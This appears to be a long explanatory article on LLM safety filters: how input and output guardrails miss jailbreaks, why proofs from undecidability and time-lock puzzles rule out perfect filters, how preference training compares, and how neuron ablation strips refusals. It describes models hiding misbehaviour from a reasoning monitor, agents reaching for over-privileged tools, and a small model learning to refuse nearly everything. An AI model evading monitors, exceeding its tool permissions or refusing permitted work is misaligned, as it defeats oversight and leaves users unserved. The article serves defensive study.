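The benchmark scores each message separately, so it doesn't measure how often both checks fail in the same conversation. If each check missed 4.7% independently, about 0.2% of cases where both the user's message and the assistant's reply were bad would get through, compared with 4.7% if their errors overlapped completely. Some overlap is likely because both checks use the same model. Neither check inspects tool calls, so they would probably have passed both the complaint and the assistant's reply in the earlier example.

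*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compared three unnamed cloud platforms in early 2025. Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, ran the same language model on each platform and set every filter to its strictest level. The team sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts that had worked in earlier tests.

With the input filters off, the model itself refused 109 of the 123 jailbreak prompts, which left only 14 responses for the output filters to catch.

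| Platform | Harmful answers the output filter missed, out of 14 | Harmful answers delivered with the input filter on | Harmless prompts the input filter blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 13.1% |

On Platform 3, the model failed on 11.4% of the jailbreak prompts and the filter missed 43% of those failures, so 4.9% got past both. A filter's miss rate on harmful text in general would not have predicted this, because the combined result depends on how often the filter misses answers that the model wrongly agreed to write, and those may be harder to recognise. Fourteen cases are too few for a reliable ranking, Palo Alto Networks sells its own security products, and the platforms have had almost two years to improve.

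### Order, crashes and time-outs

Companies usually run the checks that take the least compute first, as in a cascade. A check also has to finish before the harm it is meant to prevent. An output classifier that blocks the support assistant's reply can't recall an email that the assistant has already sent.

The sequence of layers also affects accuracy when one of them edits text. If a filter removes card numbers from a message before any other layer reads it, fewer systems handle sensitive data. But if the filter mistakes an order number for a card number and removes it, the model can't find the order.

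Any check can crash or time out. A system that then lets the request through fails open, and one that stops it fails closed. If a layer with a 10% miss rate fails open and times out on a random 1% of requests, its miss rate rises only to 10.9%. But an attacker who learned to cause time-outs could avoid the check every time.

Failing closed also blocks legitimate requests. Five checks that each break down on 0.1% of requests would together stop about 0.5% of requests, as many as a classifier with a 0.5% false-block rate. The kitchen company could choose whether each layer fails open or closed. The assistant can still answer questions about opening hours if the input classifier is down, but it should not issue refunds while the refund rules are unavailable.

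Persona Guardrail rejects prompts that are too long for its classifier. These prompts make up 2.1% of Uber's production traffic. If the agent refuses to answer them and most are harmless, the length limit causes more false blocks than the classifier does.

### What to do with a flagged request

Instead of blocking a message, the company can redact a card number and pass on the rest, or send the case to a member of staff. It can also warn the model about a suspicious document, as auto mode does. A false alarm then does little harm, but the protection still relies on a model that the document might mislead.

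Referring cases to people can make a check look better than it is. In Yang's test, GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if reviewers would have stopped all 47, and 9.8% if they would have stopped none. Since tired reviewers approve most of what they see, a company should know which assumption a published figure uses.

Another response is to hand the request to a weaker model, as Claude Fable 5's safeguards do. At launch in June 2026, Anthropic applied this to requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities), and told users whenever it happened. Anthropic said in the launch announcement that it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and called it "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

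Handing flagged requests from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8 works when the danger comes from abilities that only Fable 5 has. Someone who triggers the cybersecurity classifier gets only the help Opus 4.8 can give. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 with its safeguards performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of hacking skill. A user flagged by mistake gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, which makes a low threshold for flagging easier to accept.

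Switching to a weaker model doesn't help with requests that no model should answer, so Opus has its own safeguards and may also block them. It wouldn't prevent the kitchen company's mistaken refunds either, because a weaker model would pay out the same money.

A false alarm can affect more than one answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so a document can trigger the switch even if the user's question is harmless. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. The newer Fable 5.2 works the same way.

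Developers who use Fable 5 in their own products have to switch on the handover to a weaker model, and their software has to handle the handover's failures. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes these failures and calls a classifier's block a "refusal". Only a classifier's decision triggers the handover, not an overload or a server error. If the weaker model is overloaded, the block stands, so the system fails closed. A block can also arrive when part of the answer is already on the user's screen, and the developer should discard that part unless a second model takes over.

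## What filters cannot do in principle

Engineers can usually make a guardrail more accurate, but for some rules and some models they can never make it perfect. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that no algorithm can enforce certain rules without error, however long it runs. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter can also fail because it has much less computing time than the model it guards. Both proofs concern simplified guardrails, so their practical importance depends on how well their assumptions fit real systems.

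### Sound, permissive and exact guards

Amer and colleagues define a guard as a program that reads the prompt and the model's output and always returns a verdict, either "block" or "pass". They treat a policy as a fixed set of forbidden texts. A guard can have three properties:

- It is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, so its miss rate is zero.
- It is permissive if it passes every permitted output, so its false-block rate is zero.
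- It is exact if it is both sound and permissive.

Soundness alone is easy, because a guard that blocks everything is sound. Permissiveness alone is just as easy, because a guard can pass everything.

The theorem applies to a model that can produce any finite text, given the right prompt and random choices. An exact guard exists for such a model if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine, for every text, whether the policy forbids it.

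If such an algorithm exists, the company can use it as the guard, which proves one half of the claim. For the other half, suppose someone already has an exact guard, and take any text w.

1. Run the model on one combination of prompt and random choices after another, in a fixed order, until it produces w. The search must end, because the model can produce any text.
2. Give the guard w, together with the prompt that produced it.
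3. Read the verdict. Because the guard is exact, it blocks w if the policy forbids w and passes it otherwise.

These steps work for every text, so together they are an algorithm that decides whether a text complies with the policy. If no such algorithm can exist, an exact guard cannot exist either.

If a policy is undecidable, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many texts. If a guard were wrong on only finitely many, engineers could store the right verdicts for those texts in a table, and the corrected guard would decide the policy, which is impossible. A sound guard, which never allows a forbidden text, must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones. The same limits apply when the guard is a language model, because a language model is also an algorithm.

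### A list of phrases and a rule about harm

If the kitchen company forbids its assistant to write "guaranteed refund" or any of fifty similar phrases, a simple program can enforce the ban exactly by reading each reply once from left to right and finding every banned phrase. The assistant could still promise a refund in other words, so the program would not fully achieve what the company wanted.

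Now suppose the rule forbids any text that would cause harm if someone followed it. Take a program Q that only calculates, and consider this text:

"Run Q. When it finishes, delete the customer database."

Following the text causes harm if the program Q eventually finishes and is harmless if Q runs forever. Q might, for example, try whole numbers one by one until it finds one with a certain property, so the guard would have to determine whether any such number exists. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will finish. An exact guard for this rule would be such an algorithm, so no exact guard can exist.

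A sensible company would block every text that tells someone to delete the database. It would wrongly block the versions in which Q never finishes, but nobody would miss them. Amer and colleagues reply that wrongly blocked text can be useful. For instance, a strict filter on a security tool might hide an unfamiliar way to find a flaw. They give no example of this happening, but their proof doesn't show that the infinitely many blocked texts are useless either.

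The proof also assumes a reader who follows every instruction exactly and has unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues state that the theorem is not about persuasion, so it doesn't show that a guard must fail to recognise a message that would manipulate a real customer.

A rule against false statements has a similar problem. A theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931 implies that no algorithm can sort all the true statements of arithmetic from the false ones, although an algorithm can do this for statements that involve only addition. Narrowing a policy's subject can therefore make the policy enforceable.

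### The earlier argument

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues had already applied this kind of reasoning to language models in *LLM Censorship* (2023). They used Rice's theorem of 1953, which generalises Turing's result. It shows that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it behaves in a given way, unless all programs do or none do. Since language models can write programs, no filter can correctly classify every program they might write as harmful or harmless. Amer and colleagues credit this argument and extend it in several ways, including by giving a full account of when an exact guard exists.

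Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have finite memory and produce answers of limited length. They therefore gave a second argument that also works for short texts. If a model can write its answer in any reversible code, and the recipient may know how to decode it, then any harmless-looking text could be an encoded version of a forbidden one. A filter that has to treat an encoded text like the original must either block everything or pass everything.

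This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the recipient could know any possible code. If a code turns "Your refund is on its way" into a recipe for a weapon, the code contains most of the recipe, so the recipient already had most of it. Codes that people could agree on in advance are a more realistic worry, but the theorem doesn't show how often a filter would miss them.

Glukhov and colleagues also noted that a person could combine several individually harmless answers into something forbidden. They concluded that developers should treat filtering as a computer security problem, not only a machine learning problem, and suggested remedies such as controlling who has access to a model and monitoring how people use it. Security engineers have long worked with problems they can't solve completely. For example, Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no algorithm can identify every computer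 virus without error, but antivirus software has still been useful.

### Limited length, average error and attackers

Every deployed model has a maximum answer length, so the number of possible answers is finite. In principle, a table could list the right verdict for each. An exact guard therefore exists for any fixed length, even when the policy is undecidable over all finite texts.

Such a table would be far too large to build, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 possible answers of 1,000 tokens. A better-designed guard might not need a table, but Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable policy, no single method can construct an exact guard for every length. Their proof leaves open whether a particular system has an exact guard that needs little compute.

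The theorem also applies regardless of how often a model writes each text. Suppose 99.9% of a model's answers come from a finite set of texts. A guard could pass the permitted texts in that set and block everything else. It would never miss a forbidden answer, and it would wrongly block at most 0.1% of answers. Amer and colleagues show that such a guard exists for any policy and any error rate above zero. No general method can find it if the policy is undecidable, but because it exists, the theorem sets no minimum for average error. The low false-block rates that Anthropic reports are therefore consistent with the theorem.

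Low average error is less reassurance against people who search for the mistakes. Amer and colleagues give a lower limit on the expected loss per use:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ is the attacker's chance of getting a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the smallest loss from such an output. If one support conversation in 1,000 comes from a fraudster, 5% of those fraud attempts succeed, and each success costs the company at least $200, the company loses at least one cent per conversation on average. At 10,000 conversations a day, that is at least $100 a day. The guard's accuracy on ordinary customers doesn't affect this minimum.

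For these reasons, Amer and colleagues advise against rules that a system must "never" produce a kind of output defined by its meaning or effect. They recommend that policymakers instead set a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated adversary. A regulator can test whether a system meets that rate, but no amount of testing could confirm that it will never produce the forbidden output.

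### Stopping an action instead of predicting it

A guard judges a text before anyone acts on it, whereas Amer and colleagues define a monitor as something that sees each action of a running program just before it happens and can stop the program. The companion theorem is that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions the policy forbids.

For a list of forbidden actions, that is always possible. The monitor compares the next action with the list and stops the program if it finds a match. In the example with program Q, a guard has to predict whether the program will ever reach the step that deletes the database. A monitor can wait, because it has to stop the deletion only if Q finishes.

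The theorem covers sequences of actions as well as single actions. Progent's rules check each call separately, but a monitor that records earlier refunds can enforce a limit on the total refunded for an order, without false blocks or misses.

This is the strongest theoretical reason to control an agent at the point where it acts. A few lines of code can enforce "no more than $200 in refunds per order" exactly, while a classifier that reads the agent's plan can only estimate whether it will break the rule. But the guarantee holds only if the company can list the forbidden actions, the monitor sees every action, and the monitor can stop each one. Real systems often fail to meet the last two conditions because an agent may have ways to bypass the monitor, like those that Toyoda and colleagues list.

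Some actions, such as sending an email, deliver text. The monitor can check the email's address exactly, but to decide whether the words would cause harm, it has to solve the same problem as a guard. Amer and colleagues prove that it can't do this without error when the policy is undecidable. The company can avoid this problem if the recipient is another of its own agents, because a second monitor can check what that agent does after reading the email.

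A monitor can only stop a program, so it can't make the program do what it should. It can prevent a refund to the wrong customer, but it can't ensure that Maria Santos gets the refund she is owed.

No general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do. But if a program must finish within a known number of steps, a guard can run it in isolation and observe the result. Sandboxes that run a command before approving it, such as Flowsh and Caper, rely on this exception.

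### When the model has more time than the filter

Even when an exact guard exists, it may be too slow to use. Companies want filters that use much less compute than the model, and Ball and colleagues studied what a filter loses under that limit.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. The sender can lock a message quickly, but anyone else needs a long calculation to open it. In the original version, the sender multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number r. The key to the message is:

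r^(2^t) mod n

This is the remainder after squaring r a total of t times and dividing by n. Someone who knows only r and n has to do the squarings one after another, because each needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. The sender, who knows p and q, can first replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

For instance, if p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n is 77 and 2^10 is 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the sender only has to calculate 2^4 = 16. Squaring 2 ten times modulo 77 gives the same answer. Real puzzles use primes with hundreds of digits and a much larger t.

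The result from Ball and colleagues depends on the "cryptographic assumption" that there is no other shortcut. Decades of experience support this assumption, but nobody has proved it. A powerful quantum computer would break this version of the puzzle, though cryptographers have designed other versions that may resist one.

The theorem starts with any model M and any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts. Ball and colleagues show how to construct a second model, M′, and a second source of prompts, with three properties:

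- Each prompt from the second source conceals a harmful request, and M′ answers it much as M would have answered the request openly.
- M′ gives the same answers as M to almost all of the harmless prompts.
- No filter that is much faster than M′ can do appreciably better than guessing at telling the two sources apart.

M′ has enough time to open the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. A filter could still stop the harmful prompts by rejecting every prompt, including the harmless ones. Under further assumptions, Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

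If the model takes about t steps to produce a token, a "much faster" filter is one that takes far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is some constant between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters that take far fewer than a million steps, or one millionth of the model's work. The proof shows only that some suitable ε exists, so it doesn't establish how large a gap would matter in a real system.

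*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, concludes that filtering needs about as much computation as the model itself, as well as access to the model's internals. This conclusion goes further than the theorem about prompts. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers added about 24% to the computation required, which is less than the model itself uses but may be far more than the amount the theorem proves insufficient.

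### Harm that an output filter cannot recognise

An output filter has more information than a prompt filter and might succeed in the construction above. M′ answers the concealed request in ordinary language, so a classifier that reads the answer could still recognise a weapon recipe. The prompt theorem alone therefore doesn't show that a system checking both prompts and answers must fail.

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters. For any model, there is a second model and a measure of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's harmless outputs. This holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model.

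The proof depends heavily on its measure of harm. Neither the model nor the filter has access to this measure, and evaluating it may take far longer than either can run. Ball and colleagues compare it to judging an output by its eventual effects in the world. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients. The harm might become clear only after the company had followed the plan for years.

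Many harms that filters are meant to stop are much easier to recognise. Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to detect. An expert can usually tell from the text whether it explains how to make a nerve agent, and the kitchen company can look up whether a refund went to the right customer. The theorem is more relevant to advice whose consequences nobody can check in advance, which people would also struggle to judge.

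*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) builds on this result by restating it within a general framework that also covers how developers collect data and train a model.

### Intelligence and judgment

Ball and colleagues use these theorems to argue more broadly that an aligned AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. They compare a powerful model to a brain in a vat, with one filter on its inputs and another on its outputs. In their view, if the brain has no good judgment of its own, the filters can't supply it.

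Ball and colleagues apply this argument to a 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues for a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals and could check the actions of other systems. Bengio and colleagues accept that the guard would have to be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system, since the trusted one would be just as capable and probably cost about the same.

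A safety filter may be trustworthy for a narrow job even if people cannot trust it with everything. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is itself a Claude model, yet it caught most of the agent's overeager actions in Anthropic's March test. A separate classifier can therefore correct some of an agent's errors in judgment, though it is not guaranteed to correct them all.

The conference version leaves the claim about intelligence and judgment out of its title and abstract. It keeps the narrower conclusion that external filters can't ensure safety without access to the model's internals.

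### Constructed models and real ones

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presented the result as one that should hold for every filter-based system, including future ones. Marinov and Fitzgerald's *Lecture 18* (2026), notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT, interprets the result more narrowly. For every honest model, there is an altered model that defeats the filter. This doesn't mean anyone can defeat the filter around a model a company has trained honestly. An attacker needs no secret agreement with the altered model, but somebody must first build a model that checks for hidden messages and follows them.

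Ball and colleagues admit that such a model may seem contrived, but they note that weaknesses once thought artificial have led to real thefts, such as the loss of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network in 2016. They also argue that a regulator may have to rely on a filter around a model it can't inspect, and would want that filter to work whatever the model is like inside. A single counterexample shows that no fast filter can guarantee this.

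The second defence is more convincing. The theorem is a serious problem for an auditor who can only prompt a model and read its answers, because the altered model behaves normally on almost all ordinary prompts. For a company guarding a model it trained itself, the theorem matters mainly because attackers may exploit any gap in ability between the model and its filter.

Some evidence supports the warning. In 2025, Fairoze and colleagues designed an attack, inspired by the theorem, that obtained forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots. Quanta Magazine describes this as a failure of the chatbots' filters, while Ball and colleagues describe it as a failure of safety mechanisms inside the models. If Ball and colleagues are right, the attack is evidence that a model's own training can leave the same gap.

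The theorem covers external filters, so it doesn't apply to a probe, which reads the model's activations. In the construction, the model does the slow work of opening the puzzle, and a probe might detect the harmful request in the activations without repeating that work. Nobody has proved that it would, and a hostile designer might build a model that hides the request from probes as well. Amer and colleagues regard results from probes as evidence about particular systems, not as a general guarantee. Still, the theorem gives a reason to prefer a check inside the model to an external one when both use equally little compute.

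The same lecture notes point out that the theorem doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model. Such a filter might still fail, because attackers could design prompts to fool the filter itself.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, extend the discussion from filters to training. They argue that preference training mostly changes how likely each answer is, without making any answer impossible. In simplified form:

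P_new(y) = P_old(y) × w(y) / Z

Here w(y) is a positive weight that training gives to answer y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a harmful answer was possible before training, it remains possible afterwards. This alone is not alarming, since training could lower the answer's probability from one in a thousand to one in a trillion.

Dutt and colleagues also put several simple filters around a range of current models and let the filters make more and more queries. The measured rate of harmful answers fell at first, then levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter. This plateau is weak evidence that the rate has a true minimum, because some filters relied on keyword scores and the researchers also used keywords to decide which answers were harmful. A keyword test can miss a harmful answer in unusual words, and it can count a refusal as harmful because the refusal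 names the attack. A better filter or a better measure of harm might have given a much lower figure.

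## Why filters do not replace preference-based alignment

Training only makes some answers more likely and others less likely, which Dutt and colleagues consider a weakness, but this suits most of what the kitchen company wants from its assistant. A filter separates permitted answers from forbidden ones, while human preferences also rank the permitted answers. "Please contact the manufacturer" breaks no rule, but it is a poor reply to Maria Santos if the company could refund her kettle at once.

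### A filter as a special case of training

Let p₀(y) be the original model's probability of giving answer y, p(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Preference training maximises the average reward minus the penalty for drifting from the original model, which can be written as a sum over all answers:

Σ p(y) · [r(y) − β ln(p(y)/p₀(y))]

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, so the expression in square brackets must have the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives:

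p(y) = p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues built Direct Preference Optimization on this formula.

Suppose a perfect filter discards every forbidden answer and makes the model try again until an answer passes. The same formula gives the resulting distribution, with a reward of minus infinity for forbidden answers and zero for all others. The forbidden answers disappear, and the rest keep their relative probabilities.

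For example, suppose the original model gives a good answer 20% of the time, a mediocre one 70% and a harmful one 10%. Preference training uses rewards of 2, 0 and −4, with β = 1. Training then multiplies the three probabilities by about 7.4, 1 and 0.018, and divides them by their new total.

| System | Good | Mediocre | Harmful | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0% |
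| Filter that tries again | 22% | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Filter that only blocks | 20% | 70% | 0% | 10% |
| Preference training | 68% | 32% | 0.1% | 0% |

With either filter, mediocre answers remain 3.5 times as common as good ones, whereas after training, good answers are about twice as common as mediocre ones. Most real filters block an answer without requesting another, so one customer in ten would get a refusal. If the company used the same filter with the trained model, the filter would block only about one answer in 1,200.

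A higher β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour during training. With β = 4, 31% of its answers are good and 3% are harmful. With β = 0.5, 94% are good and about three in a million are harmful. But a low β also leaves the model freer to exploit mistakes in the reward model, so real training can't set β close to zero.

A company can also apply preferences without changing the model. It could generate four answers to each question and use a reward model to pick the best. In the example, at least one of the four would be good 59% of the time, and all four would be harmful once in 10,000 questions. This quadruples the cost of generating answers, but it shows that the filter is limited by its yes-or-no verdict, not by its position outside the model.

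The ranking comes from people's comparisons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, give the quantity that Direct Preference Optimization minimises for each pair of answers:

loss = −ln σ(β ln[p(y_c)/p₀(y_c)] − β ln[p(y_r)/p₀(y_r)])

Here y_c is the answer people chose, y_r is the one they rejected, and σ is the sigmoid function from earlier sections. By the formula for p(y), each β ln[p/p₀] equals that answer's reward plus a constant, and the constants cancel. Training therefore raises the implied reward of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one. In safety training, the pair might be a refusal and a harmful answer, but it can also be two harmless answers, one of which solves the customer's problem.

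### Rewarding the best permitted answer

Preference training can still produce a model that behaves much like a filter. If trainers reward a refusal whenever a request looks dangerous, the model learns to refuse many harmless requests too. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI propose judging the answer instead of the request. The training penalises answers that break the policy and rewards helpfulness within it, as Ball and Haupt summarise it in *Don't Walk the Line* (2026).

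Ball and Haupt also reproduce the scale that Yuan and colleagues use to grade helpfulness:

1. The answer is a flat refusal or has no value to the user.
2. It gives no direct help but teaches the user something about safety.
3. It helps with part of the request or offers a useful alternative.
4. It answers fully and in detail.

Suppose a customer's kettle keeps switching off too early, and she asks how to disable the automatic shut-off. Full instructions would score 4 for helpfulness, but following them could cause a fire, so the training would penalise them. A refusal would be safe but score only 1. Explaining that limescale can trip the switch early, and how to remove it, would be a better response and score at least 3. A filter would pass both the refusal and the limescale advice.

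This approach is especially useful when the user's intent is unclear, because the same advice is suitable whether the customer is careless or only annoyed. Safe-completion training still needs a policy, just as a filter does, because the trainers have to decide which details are too dangerous to give.

### Training a model against its own filter

A developer who already has a filter could use its verdicts to train the model, penalising every blocked answer. Ball and Haupt argue that this can make the whole system less reliable. Suppose the filter blocks any answer with a score of 0.5 or more. An answer that scores 0.49 earns the same reward as one that scores 0.05, and the drift penalty discourages any change beyond what is needed to pass. Answers therefore tend to gather just below the threshold, where a small scoring error can let a harmful answer through or block a harmless one.

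Ball and Haupt support this with a short theorem. Let t be the filter's score and τ its threshold. U₀(t) is the value of showing an answer with score t, and U₁(t) is the value of blocking it. They assume that U₀ never rises as the score goes up, that U₁ never falls, and that the developer has set the threshold where the two are equal. The value of the system is then:

U(t) = max{U₀(t), U₁(t)}

U follows the falling curve U₀ below the threshold and the rising curve U₁ above it, so it is lowest at the threshold. For instance, suppose the score t is the true probability of harm, and each correct decision is worth 1 and each wrong one −1. At a score of 0.5, the system's average value is 0, while at 0.1 or 0.9 it is 0.8.

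Their training method, Boundary Guidance, adds a bonus for distance from the threshold:

R(x, y) = u(x, y) + |t(x, y) − 0.5|

Here x is the prompt, and u is a helpfulness score from a separate reward model. An answer with a filter score of 0.45 gets a bonus of 0.05, while answers with scores of 0.05 and 0.95 both get 0.45. The answer at 0.95 gets the larger bonus because the filter can easily catch it. But a blocked answer is of little use to a customer, so answers on the two sides of the threshold are rarely equally good, and the helpfulness score has to account for this difference.

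Ball and Haupt tested the method on four open-weight models, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. About half of the 7,880 training prompts were jailbreak attempts, and the rest were ordinary instructions and openly harmful questions. GPT-4.1 graded the final output of the filtered system for helpfulness, from 1 to 4, and for harmfulness, where lower is better. A blocked answer received the lowest grade for both.

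| Model | Helpfulness / harmfulness before training | After Boundary Guidance | After training on the guard's score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 / 0.27 | 2.26 / 0.17 | 1.40 / 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 / 0.19 | 2.75 / 0.04 | 2.75 / 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 / 0.07 | 2.66 / 0.04 | 2.67 / 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 / 0.14 | 2.71 / 0.03 | 2.80 / 0.05 |

Boundary Guidance reduced harmfulness in all four models. Helpfulness rose significantly in the smallest Qwen model and Gemma. It fell slightly in the largest model, but the drop was not statistically significant.

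The last column shows the results without the helpfulness score. The smallest model learned to refuse almost everything, because a refusal is clearly safe and earns nearly the full bonus. Its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24. The larger models did not collapse this way, which Ball and Haupt attribute to their greater capacity. However, Qwen2.5-7B also lost much of its helpfulness when they replaced Llama Guard 2 with smaller guards, falling from 2.99 to 2.10 with the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma.

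Another variant trained the model to rely on the filter. When a prompt looked harmful, training rewarded more obviously harmful answers, so that the filter could catch them more easily. Harmfulness rose in three of the four models, from 0.14 to 0.27 in the largest, and helpfulness fell in all four. The models had become more likely to write harmful answers, and the filter missed some of them.

These results support the remedy better than the diagnosis. Ball and Haupt compared their models with the original ones, not with models trained only to avoid the filter, so they didn't show how many answers such training pushes towards the threshold. They ran each training setup only once and limited answers to 96 tokens. They also leave open what happens when a company later replaces the filter, a serious gap because easy replacement is one of a filter's main advantages.

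Training a model against a filter can also make the filter a worse check. If the filter confidently gives some harmful answers a low harm score, training may teach the model to write more of them. Ball and Haupt cite a related warning by Baker and colleagues, who used one model to monitor another's written reasoning. Too much training pressure against such a monitor can lead a model to hide its misbehaviour.

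### Choosing among permitted tools

Agents also have to choose among permitted options. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) created scenarios to test this choice and measured how often agents running on 11 models used a powerful tool while they still had a standard one left to try. Parkinson and colleagues later used the scenarios to test privilege labels. An allowlist of the tools would have allowed every choice, because the agent had authority to use both kinds.

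The rate was above 30% for six of the 11 models and reached 64.9% for Qwen3-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were below 10%. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 of the 544 scenarios, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Yang and colleagues tested whether AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful tasks, also teaches them restraint with tools.

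| Model | Harmful-task score, before and after | Premature use of powerful tools, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 67.4% → 10.5% | 68.8% → 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9% → 6.7% | 50.4% → 60.7% |

The agents became much better at refusing harmful tasks, but one got only slightly better at choosing tools and the other got worse at it. Training therefore has to include the preference the developer wants, or something close enough for the model to learn it indirectly.

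For their own method, Yang and colleagues first trained models to imitate 1,994 examples of careful tool use. They then used reinforcement learning with these basic rewards:

- 1 for finishing the task with standard tools alone
- 0.3 for trying every standard tool before turning to a powerful one
- 0.1 for most other attempts that avoid powerful tools
- −1 for using a powerful tool too early

Unlike a list of allowed tools, these rewards rank several permitted ways of doing the task. In one scenario, a user wants to correct an article's publication time, but the usual editing tool is down for maintenance. Before training, Qwen3-4B switched to an administrator's tool that skips the normal checks. After training, it submitted a correction request through the editors' usual system and succeeded on a second try after the first timed out.

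The rate of premature use fell to 27.0% for Qwen3-8B, 39.7% for Qwen3-4B and 18.9% for a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before acting. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics fell by at most two percentage points. A prompt that told the models to prefer low-privilege tools and to retry after errors helped less, and its effect weakened after a tool failed.

The comparison probably favours training. The training scenarios followed the same design as the test, including standard tools that fail once and then work, so the models may have learned to handle that specific pattern. Prompts may also work better on larger models. Parkinson and colleagues nearly eliminated premature use on one such model with labels and an instruction. Removing the powerful tools would cut the rate to zero for any model, but the agent could not then do the few tasks that need them.

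### The case for relying on filters

Preference training is poorly suited to rules that a system should almost never break. In the earlier example, a reward of −4 left about one harmful answer in 1,200. Reducing that to one in a million would require a reward of about −10.7. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer a mediocre answer with a reward of 0 to the harmful answer 98.2% of the time if the harmful answer's reward was −4, and 99.998% of the time if it was −10.7. Measuring that difference directly would take tens of thousands of comparisons and raters who almost never made a mistake.

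A developer can avoid this problem by setting a large penalty manually, but that requires writing a rule, as a filter does. The training data must also include examples of the rare harm. The chemical weapon requests in the earlier example made up only 100 of 10 million messages, so a random sample of 50,000 conversations would probably contain none. A developer can instead generate thousands of examples for a classifier and set its threshold for that harm alone.

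Filters are also easier to change and inspect than a model's training. Anthropic could retrain one classifier to fix the weakness found in Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and a company can count a new filter's errors in a shadow deployment before the filter blocks anything. Changing a model's training can affect every answer it gives, including ones unrelated to the problem.

Ramnauth and colleagues compare guardrails with the safety systems around robots. Even when a robot has learned to behave safely, engineers add a separate layer that can stop it, because sensors make mistakes and small errors can build up. By this argument, better training reduces how often the separate layer has to act but doesn't remove the need for it.

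Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that preference training adapts a model to a job but isn't a method for guaranteeing safety. People give inconsistent feedback, the reward model may learn the wrong objective from it, and nobody can list every harmful ability of a model trained on so much text. Testing can't guarantee safety either, because even an ordinary program with 30 independent yes-or-no branches has more than a billion possible paths, and a language model can receive far more different prompts than that.

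But they don't think filters guarantee safety either, because of the undecidability results described in the previous section. They acknowledge the evidence that classifiers can make jailbreaking harder. Their argument therefore counts against any claim that a method provides perfect safety, but it doesn't settle which method reduces harm more.

### How easily someone can undo the training

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (November 2026) are concerned that safety training may depend on a very small part of the model. In several earlier studies, disabling 1% to 5% of a network's neurons removed much of its tendency to refuse while leaving its other abilities largely intact. Disabling neurons requires access to the model's parameters, so it mainly threatens open-weight models.

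An alternative form of preference training gives the model more than one way to produce a refusal. It identifies the neurons that contribute most to refusals and switches them off in stages, while training the rest of the network to prefer safe answers. At the end, it switches all the neurons back on.

The training set had only 2,000 examples, half of them safety preferences and half harmless requests. The researchers then repeated an attack that disables safety neurons and graded the answers from 0, for a refusal or useless reply, to 1, for detailed harmful help. They used the highest score from five attempts at each request.

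| Model | Harm score under attack, original | After the new training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.11 |
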